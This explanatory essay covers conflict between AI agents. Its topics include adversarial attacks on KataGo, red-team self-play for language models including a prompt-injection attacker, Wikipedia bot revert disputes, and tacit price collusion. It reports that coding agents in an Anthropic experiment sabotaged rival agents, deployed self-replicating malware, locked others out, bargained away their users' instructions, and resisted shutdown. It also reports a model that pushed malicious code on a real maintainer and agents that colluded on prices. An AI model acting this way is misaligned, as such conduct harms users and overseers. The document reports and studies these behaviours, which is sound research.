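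The proofs cover games much simpler than a GAN. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends the guarantee to some games with more complicated payoffs, including one where the plain method spirals outwards but the optimistic one converges. But *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds that cycling also occurs in a large class of games whose payoffs curve irregularly, as they do with neural networks.

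### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

In idealised self-play, a program provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether real self-play had come close. They trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing itself.

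Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It steered the game to positions where KataGo passed too early and lost under the scoring rules for computer Go. They then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

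The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it exposed a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

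In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The original ring attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used a little search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, a defender trained against the latest attacker, then an attacker trained against the new defender, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table gives win rates for attackers trained against each defence. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

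| Defence | Search by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| No early passing (2022) | 4,096 | 96% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023 version) | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, with more training (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
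| Nine rounds of attack and defence (2024) | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer (2024) | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. In the nine-round experiment, defenders could generally beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers could beat all the earlier defenders, so both sides were gaining skill rather than cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. Yet a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much training compute. When the defender searched more, at 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of games.

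Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. All of these results are for versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and later versions may do better or worse.

### Repeated attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

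Researchers now train language models in similar games, with one model writing prompts meant to produce unsafe answers and the other trying to answer safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If any prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender could do better by switching to a policy that always gives safe answers. The proof depends on the reward model recognising every unsafe answer. It also doesn't establish that training will reach the equilibrium, and the Go results are a reason to doubt that it will.

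Measured robustness has nevertheless improved. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that four adaptive attack methods succeeded 45% to 62% of the time before game-based training and 7% to 25% of the time after it. A model can become safe by refusing everything, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which compares its set-up to a GAN, also rewards the defender for answering harmless prompts helpfully.

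OpenAI ran the largest published experiment of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later attackers were better against nearly all versions of the defender, and the defender became steadily more robust on tests outside its training. This looks like escalation in skill, as in Go.

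When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders at once. The full run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In one exercise, the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89% of attacks in other tests, where the attacks and tasks were unfamiliar. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

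Whether such contests cycle seems to depend partly on whether training keeps old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Each battle divided a fixed total score among the programs, so one program's gain was the others' loss. When each new program trained only against the previous winner, many sets of three programs beat each other in a circle. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%. Across 96 separate runs, the programs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not. But the trend was weak, and if it continued as fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

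*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents wrote programs to attack and defend simulated robots over eight generations. In the driving version, the defender scores 1 if the car reaches its goal, −1 if it crashes or leaves the road and 0 if time runs out, and the attacker scores the opposite. All five matches in the second generation ended in timeouts. The defender then added a program that could take over the controls directly, and in the third generation the car reached its goal every time. In the fourth, an attacker triggered the condition that made that program switch itself off, and the car crashed.

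A simulated humanoid robot fared worse, completing its walk in only 11 of 90 trials against attacks that had stopped it when it was undefended. Benaharon and colleagues ran each version once, so another run might have gone differently. But in both versions, attackers and defenders were still rewriting their programs in response to each other in the eighth generation.

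## Wikipedia bots that reverted each other

The bots that maintained Wikipedia in its first fifteen years were rule-based programs written by volunteers. Unlike the coding agents in the robot experiment, they couldn't rewrite their own programs, so two bots with clashing rules could undo each other's edits for years. Two groups of researchers studied overlapping edit histories and came to opposite conclusions about how often this happened.

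A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account. Bots do repetitive work such as repairing links, correcting spelling and undoing vandalism, and in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, removing all changes made since. Wikipedia keeps every version, so researchers can find reverts automatically by searching a page's history for two versions with identical text. This method works in any language, but it can't identify the reason for a revert.

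### The count of 105 reverts per bot

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years (2001 to 2010). On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while human editors averaged 3.

Both averages are totals per account, and bots make far more edits than people do. Relative to the number of edits, reverts were less common between bots (about 0.2% of edits on English Wikipedia) than between people (about 7.9%). Tsvetkova and colleagues say that bots' higher count does not mean they fight more than humans.

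The differences between editions also depend on whether reverts are counted per bot or per edit. Bots on German Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 24 times, compared with 185 times on Portuguese Wikipedia. Per edit, the rates are much closer, at 0.4% and 0.6%, and English Wikipedia has the lowest rate of all 13 editions. According to the paper, the German–Portuguese difference disappears after accounting for editing volume. But *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024), written by one of the paper's co-authors, still gives the Portuguese figure as seven times the German one, without that correction.

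Reverts between particular pairs of bots gave stronger evidence of conflict. In 46% of bot pairs on English Wikipedia, one bot returned at least one of the other's reverts, compared with 9% of human pairs. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, whereas human editors tended to respond after two minutes, a day or a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the bots' slow pace to the systematic way they work through articles and to Wikipedia's limits on how fast they may edit. The interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017) contrasts human conflicts, which escalate quickly and then disappear, with bot reverts, which can continue steadily for years.

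However, this analysis pools the reverts between two bots across every article they both edited. Two bots that repair the same kind of link on thousands of pages could revert each other for years without ever clashing twice on the same page.

### A revert without a conflict

Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer (2017), in *Wikipedia bots fight*, objected that reverts often show conflict between people, but the study had not checked whether they also show conflict between bots. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) then investigated this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, and followed individual cases through page histories, approval requests and discussions. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that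 runs it, which gave them inside knowledge and perhaps a stake in the answer.

One of their cases involves Xqbot and DarknessBot, a pair the original team had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict. Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States has had several titles that differ only in punctuation. Title A has a hyphen, title B has a longer dash, and title C has the longer dash with spaces around it.

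1. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article from A to B. Page A became a redirect, a page that only sends readers on to another page, in this case B.
2. In February 2009, a second editor renamed the article from B to C. Page A now led to B, which led to C. Wikipedians call this a double redirect and try to avoid it.
3. Less than five hours later, Xqbot changed page A so that it led straight to C.
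4. Seven months later, a third editor renamed the article back to B, so page A led to C, which led to B.
5. DarknessBot changed page A so that it led straight to B.

Page A then had exactly the same text as before Xqbot's edit, so by the standard measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But both bots were doing the same task with the same code. If Xqbot had visited the page again, it would have found a working redirect and left it alone, whereas in a real conflict it would have undone DarknessBot's edit. Any disagreement would have been between people, and they may just have been following a style guide that had changed.

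In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. These were links to the same article in other languages, which were redundant because a central database, Wikidata, now stored them. Addbot's operator had requested permission in advance and received it within two days. By a simple count of reverts, this approved cleanup would be the most aggressive attack by one bot on others ever recorded.

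### How much was real conflict

Geiger and Halfaker found that bots rarely reverted each other back and forth on the same article. On English Wikipedia, 93.2% of the time, a revert between two bots was the only revert between them on that article. Another 5.3% of reverts belonged to exchanges of two reverts, and about 1.5% to longer ones. Half of all the reverts came at least 138 days after the edit they undid.

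The researchers classified the rest of the collection using edit summaries, the short notes that bots on English Wikipedia must write to describe each edit. They studied a set of cases, wrote text patterns for each kind of work they recognised, and applied the patterns to all the reverts. Then they checked random samples of the matches by hand and went back to the reverts that were still unclassified. They ended up with more than 60 patterns.

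Two kinds of link maintenance, fixing double redirects and updating links between language editions, made up 95.8% of the reverts to articles. Reverts that Geiger and Halfaker identified as fights, could not classify, or found labelled "revert" made up 3.5%. They concluded that real conflict accounted for no more than 4%. Their narrower estimate, about 0.5%, counts only the reverts in that 3.5% which were part of a repeated exchange on the same page and came within 180 days of the edit they undid. The table shows how each step reduces the count.

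| Reverts of one bot by another, in articles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 561,936 | 100% |
| Part of a repeated exchange on one page, and within 180 days | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| The same, leaving out work classified as routine | 3,007 | 0.5% |

The last step depends on treating link maintenance as harmless. Tsvetkova and colleagues had suggested that many of these reverts happened because language editions have different naming rules, which could lead link bots to disagree. If some of them did, the patterns would have classified their conflict as routine work. Edit summaries can also be wrong, since they record what a programmer intended a bot to do. But the 5.5% doesn't depend on the summaries, so even if all 30,642 of those reverts were part of fights, repeated fighting within six months would explain only a small share of the total.

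The two groups have not resolved their disagreement. Yasseri's chapter still describes bots reverting each other for years without anyone noticing, and it does not cite the replication. But Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote in their original paper that the conflict they observed had probably ended in 2013, when Wikidata took over the links between language editions.

A smaller follow-up from 2021, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, supports Geiger and Halfaker's view. It examined samples of edits that four bots made in January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. However, it counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so it would have missed most of the slow exchanges that started the dispute.

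### Two bots with incompatible rules

Geiger and Halfaker did confirm a conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot. A Wikipedia link can specify both the page it leads to and the words readers see. If the two are identical, writing the name once is enough. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, wrote the name twice. FrescoBot corrected faulty link formatting, including this repetition.

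1. Mathbot added a name such as Xenocrates to a list and wrote it twice in the link.
2. On its next run, which came every month or two, FrescoBot deleted the repetition.
3. At its next daily update, Mathbot put the repetition back.

The bots reverted each other 41 times from April 2010 to October 2012. Then someone raised the problem on a discussion page, and the developer fixed it.

Unlike Xqbot and DarknessBot, these two bots could not both succeed, because a page either had the repetition or didn't. Each bot would undo the other's edit whenever it returned to the page. Their developers did not fundamentally disagree about what the lists should look like, and readers saw the same words either way.

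The page history shows FrescoBot and Mathbot repeatedly reverting each other, but Mathbot's version was on the page for nearly the whole two and a half years. Mathbot had the advantage because it ran more often. It updated its lists every day, so FrescoBot's version lasted about a day each time. Yasseri reports that among human editors, the one who repeatedly reverts another is often the more experienced, while bots ignore experience.

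Bots can also revert each other much faster. In July 2016, Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, under the edit summary "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Across 15 pages, they reverted each other 396 times.

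### How Wikipedians ended the conflicts

Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the disagreements probably arose because volunteers ran bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners. Halfaker and colleagues objected that the study had overlooked Wikipedia's system for controlling bots. English Wikipedia has had some form of Bot Approvals Group since 2004. A bot may edit articles only after this committee of developers and other volunteers approves it for a specific task. Any editor can raise a problem with a bot's operator, and an operator who doesn't respond can lose the approval. Any administrator can also block a bot temporarily. Dozens of other language editions have similar rules.

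AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II clashed even though both had advance approval. The conflict was resolved by several editors reporting the problem to Cyberbot II's developer, who quickly switched the bot off, found and fixed the bug, and turned the bot back on.

Sometimes bots reverted each other because people had given them conflicting instructions. In August 2009, Wikipedians chose a longer name for a category of video games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles into the renamed category. The administrator forgot to change a separate setting, so another bot, RussBot, moved the articles back to the old category, and Cydebot then moved them again. As with the hotel manager in the opening example, one authority had given two systems incompatible instructions. RussBot's developer noticed, corrected the setting and suggested a change to Cydebot that would prevent a repeat.

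Conflicts took longer to resolve when the people behind the bots also disagreed. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of a term. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and several other bots replaced them. Mathbot's developer argued that the links helped editors who worked on mathematics articles and that the other bots should make an exception. The opposing side wanted the lists moved out of the encyclopedia proper. Dozens of people debated the question for two months and wrote 17,500 words. They agreed on a compromise that gave each side what it mainly wanted: the lists among the articles would follow the guidelines, and Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

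Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, although a conflict that nobody had discussed would also have been harder for them to recognise. That took anywhere from days for Cyberbot II to two and a half years for FrescoBot. Conflicts are resolved only if somebody notices them, and a doubled name that readers cannot see is easier to miss than a missing reference.

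### Repetition without escalation

FrescoBot's last correction to Mathbot's lists was the same kind of edit as its first. Neither bot's rules made it edit more often, change more text or try another method after the other undid its work. The two thermostats escalated because each added up its past errors, but Mathbot and FrescoBot each applied their own fixed rules to the current text of the page. Some AI coding agents do escalate when another agent overwrites their work.

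Newcomb and Mangane describe a sequence in which human editors tried to change a page that a bot called Cyberbot I was maintaining. The bot reverted them each time and they reverted it back, until one of them did what the bot couldn't and changed tactics, getting around it by moving the page.

A conflict between fixed rules wastes more effort the more often the programs run and the longer people take to stop them. Mathbot and FrescoBot wasted only 41 edits in two and a half years because FrescoBot rarely ran. Wikipedia's usual limit for bots, one edit every ten seconds, would allow more than 8,000 edits a day.

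## Coding agents given incompatible instructions

Unlike Mathbot and FrescoBot, coding agents built on language models can change their methods. They write and run programs, so an agent whose work keeps disappearing can look for the cause and try to remove it. On 13 August 2026 the Frontier Red Team, a group at the AI company Anthropic that tests models for dangerous behaviour, published an experiment in which agents did this to each other.

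### Three migrations of one program

For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started three copies of one of the company's Claude language models, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the Python backend of an application, the part that runs on a server. The researchers told each copy to migrate that backend to a different programming language (Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*). None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

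Unlike the two thermostats, which could settle at 22 degrees, the agents had no midpoint between Rust and Go, so at most one of the three users could get what they had asked for. The agents had root access (full administrative control), so any of them could shut the others out of the shared machine. Any of them could also stop and ask a human what to do.

### From overwritten work to lockout

An agent that deployed its new version might soon find a different version running in its place, because another agent had received a different instruction. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly but wrongly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work.

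The sabotage became more aggressive as the episodes went on. Agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' programs, deployed what Anthropic calls self-replicating malware, and disabled each other's accounts. Once such a script is running, the conflict continues without any agent choosing to continue it, much as the Wikipedia bots' exchanges did, but far faster. In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access.

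Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the published extracts a Mythos Preview agent considers such a lockout. It weighed a step that was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Ana's assistant faced a similar choice when it paid for priority because Ben's might. Ben's assistant could still pay as well, but an agent that has lost its access can't respond. Whoever locks the others out first wins, so an agent that expects an attack has a reason to attack first, even if it would prefer peace. Here, that expectation came from the mistaken belief that the others were hostile.

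An agent that cared only about its own migration would have reason to lock the others out even without the mistake. If it asked a human to choose among the three languages, its own might be chosen a third of the time, while a successful lockout would give it the server. An agent will therefore hold back only if it also cares about things its instruction leaves out, such as damage to other people's work. Anthropic compares this to someone asking for new shoes without mentioning that they also care about the size and price.

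### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by four endings. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Ending | What counts | Result for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One migration can go ahead |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part | One migration can go ahead |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way | Depends on the terms |
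| Unsettled | None of these happens within four hours | Nobody can rely on any version staying in place |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled when the four hours ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces.

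Many truces began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. These agents then apologised in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The 98% measures how episodes ended, not how the agents behaved along the way. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later reversed the lockout and then agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these as truces. The distinction hardly matters on a test server, but on a live system the lockout would have stopped two users' work. Whatever the agents deleted before the lockout would also be harder to restore than access.

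These reversals are one reason Anthropic says that the ability to settle conflicts is "not strictly better" in Mythos-class models, its most capable line. A model can gain the technical skill to lock out two rivals without learning to recognise that they are merely following other instructions, so a more capable model may use force sooner. Anthropic attributes the conduct of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

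The results could also support a more hopeful reading, since the two older models did worst and Mythos 5 did best. But if the LessWrong summary is right, Sonnet 5 reached more truces than Mythos Preview, even though Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper. How recent a model is may predict its conduct better than how capable it is, but nobody can separate the two with so few models, which also differ in their training.

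Tests of one agent at a time don't predict the ranking well either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which reports the model's pre-release tests, places it slightly behind Mythos Preview on general alignment, yet Mythos 5 had the higher truce rate. Developers rarely test for conflict between agents before a release. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found very few multi-agent tests of any kind in system cards.

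### A tournament that Rust was likely to win

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament they designed. They agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and give the winner the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent looked for an objective test that the others would accept. It reasoned that Rust would probably win and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a metric to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

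The proposal to measure performance was easy to accept because performance is a natural criterion, but it is also one on which Rust tends to do well. If the agents had asked which version the existing developers could maintain most easily, Go or TypeScript might have won. Careful measurement couldn't correct for this, because the choice of metric had largely decided the result before anyone ran a test. The Rust agent only needed to find a neutral-looking criterion that favored Rust. Drawing lots would have given each language the same chance. Asking the users would have added information that benchmarks can't provide, such as why they wanted three different languages.

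An essay on the blog yage.ai, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because two of the three users' requirements were lost in the agents' agreement. This seems slightly too harsh. The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever happened, and a tournament leaves a working program instead of two disabled accounts.

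The essay is right about authority, though. The users had asked the agents to carry out their instructions and had not authorised them to bargain those instructions away. When agents stand down and ask for a human, the decision goes back to people who can settle it. The tournament took the decision away from them, yet Anthropic's definition counts both outcomes as truces. Like the count of completed deals in *Echoing*, the truce rate therefore doesn't show whether each principal still has an agent working for them.

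Whether the losing users would mind depends on their situation. Three developers at one company might be pleased that somebody had benchmarked the options, but three customers who had each paid for a migration would not be. Ana and Ben both benefit when their assistants stop buying priority, whereas the Go and TypeScript users got no comparable benefit from the tournament.

Anthropic couldn't fix this just by training its models to reach more truces. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they came to defer to other agents. He also asks how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group assigns. Agents that yield easily will have fewer turf wars, but other AI systems can also more easily draw them into agreements that harm people. Training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may make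 them hold on to their current goals more tightly, which would make them harder for people to correct.

### The job queue

Anthropic also describes a conflict between agents whose instructions did not contradict each other. It asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

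The agents were competing for something scarce, as Ana and Ben were for the hotel room. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system accepts jobs in proportion to the requests each agent sends. Each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second raises its share to 30 out of 39, or 77%. Once all ten have switched, each is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 30 times as much traffic. Any agent that slowed down alone would lose most of its share, so all ten sending 30 requests a second is a Nash equilibrium if those two speeds are the only options.

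The ratio of requests to jobs is a poor measure of the damage because it doesn't show how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood of requests. If it had room for only 117, the agents wasted traffic but didn't reduce the number of jobs accepted. The figures also come from a single run. Anthropic presents the episode mainly as a failure caused by conformity, in which copies of one model all choose the same tactic. Scarcity alone gives even different agents a reason to ask more often, but agents that think alike will do so at the same moment.

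Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. *SCARCE* (2026), which studies coding agents with independent objectives, offers some support for this. Each agent has a private deadline and budget and must negotiate with the others for time on one shared machine to run its code. Over repeated encounters, the agents develop norms for who gets access. But agents can use a shared channel for any agreement they want, including collusion. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

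The yage.ai essay favors two limits that the agents cannot renegotiate, a cap on each agent's requests and a compulsory wait after each refusal. In the example with ten agents, a cap of one request a second would keep each agent's share at one tenth and remove 29 of every 30 requests. This remedy works because the agents' shares were already equal, but it could not resolve a conflict over which of three languages to use for one backend.

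### Clashes over code without sabotage

No independent team appears to have repeated the migration experiment. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest comparison. In that study, two coding agents receive requests from separate users about the same code. Of its 155 task pairs, 85 are contradictory in a milder sense than Anthropic's, because the obvious solutions to the two requests clash but some solution always satisfies both users. For example, one user wants to choose which fields a function returns and another wants compact output. The obvious way to add either feature uses the same argument position, but giving each its own parameter satisfies both users.

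A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests solved 62% of the contradictory pairs. Two Opus 4.8 agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 16%. Each agent generally wrote code that passed its own tests, but the merged program typically met only one user's requirements. This gap isn't specific to Claude, since the average for three open-weight models from other developers also fell, from 60% to 19%.

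Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Their messages often covered the right things, but some agents read them too late or never, and others agreed on a design and did not follow it. Taking turns worked better, succeeding in around half of the cases, but Mediratta and colleagues consider it impractical for large projects because each of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99.

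Opus 4.8 agents often failed to satisfy both users even when a joint solution existed, so a user whose requirement disappears from a shared codebase can't assume the conflict was unavoidable.

Agents with a common goal also clash when their instructions leave out too much detail. In *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), two Claude agents wrote parts of the same component. As the specification lost detail, the accuracy of their combined code fell from 58% to 25%, while a single agent's fell from 89% to 56%. Restoring the full specification raised accuracy to 89%, and giving the agents reports of where their code conflicted added no measurable benefit. Knowing that a conflict exists seems to help less than knowing what the other agent is supposed to build.

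Anthropic saw two other responses to such clashes when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked in the same files.

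Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. As the yage.ai essay points out, the position was only a role described in a prompt, and the agent had no power to cancel work or control a budget. In that respect it differed from the single controller that engineers put in charge of several motors.

### Accidental conflicts, privileges and copies

Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting instructions about the backend, and also gave them root access. The yage.ai essay notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the rates don't show how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic writes that behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it names no case. It published the results as a blog post, without a paper or code that would let others check them.

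At least one similar conflict arose by accident, among agents that nobody had given incompatible instructions. The system card for Mythos 5, as quoted by a reader on the discussion site Hacker News, describes agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems but sometimes started in the same directory by mistake, sharing files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that an automated safety filter was stopping their processes. The card reports a single instance of this, so its frequency is unknown.

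Work can also disappear when no agent is attacking another. In *Fleet Interference*, the developer kody-w (2026) describes losing a file listing 136 agents when a routine version-control command conflicted with a fleet of agents' constant updates. This is one person's account, but the mechanism is ordinary. An agent that finds its work gone therefore has accidental causes to consider before it suspects sabotage, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment ruled them out too quickly.

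Removing root access would prevent the lockouts. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, warns that two agents with overlapping tasks could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's authority, and he stresses the need to limit their permissions. But agents without root access can still overwrite each other's work if both have permission to change the same program. Lockouts often ended the fight, so preventing them might produce more conflicts that never settle, unless something else makes the agents stop. The yage.ai essay proposes that the surrounding system halt the agents after repeated overwrites and return the decision to a person.

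The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This similarity may make a truce easier to reach, because an agent's proposal is likely to resemble what the others would have proposed. It can also make the agents fail together, as when Anthropic's agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time. Neither result shows how Mythos 5 would treat another company's agent on the same server. Anthropic has since released a newer model, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

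In another test, Mythos 5 showed much less restraint towards an outsider. Kumari describes a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. It continued even after being told that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses on its generally available models.

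## Pricing agents competing for the same customers

The coding agents had to find each other and exchange messages before agreeing on a truce. Competing sellers can reach something similar just by watching each other's prices, even though any of them could win more customers by charging slightly less. Programs that set prices for rival sellers often end up charging well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, which is known as tacit collusion.

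### How the threat of low prices keeps prices high

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market that is simple enough to show how this works. Four sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to supply, and they all set their prices at the same moment in every round. The products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses many of its customers but not all of them. Seller $i$'s share of the possible customers is

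$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

where $p_i$ is its price. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which more people choose as prices rise. The seller's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| All four charge 1.33 (competition) | 0.08 each |
| All four charge 2.05 (joint monopoly) | 0.20 each |
| One charges 1.50, the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for each of the others |

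If the sellers meet only once, the Nash equilibrium is a price of 1.33. They would all prefer 2.05, but at that price each could gain by undercutting the others. This is the hotel assistants' problem with four players.

Repetition changes the game here too. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value a seller puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Suppose all four charge 2.05 until somebody undercuts, and then charge 1.33 forever. Holding the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

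$$\frac{0.20}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.34 + \frac{0.08\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.34-0.20}{0.34-0.08} \approx 0.54.$$

The undercutter gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. Cutting to 1.60 instead of 1.50 would earn it slightly more, 0.355, and raise the required discount factor to about 0.56. With two sellers instead of four, the same calculation gives a required discount factor of about 0.39, which is one reason economists expect collusion to be easier in markets with few firms.

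The punishment can be short. If a seller values the next round almost as much as this one, two rounds at 1.33 cost it nearly 0.24, more than it gained by undercutting. Sellers who change prices every hour meet this condition easily, because money earned an hour from now is worth practically the same as money earned now.

Patience is no help, however, if rivals don't notice an undercut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that detects an undercut with probability $\rho$:

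$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}.$$

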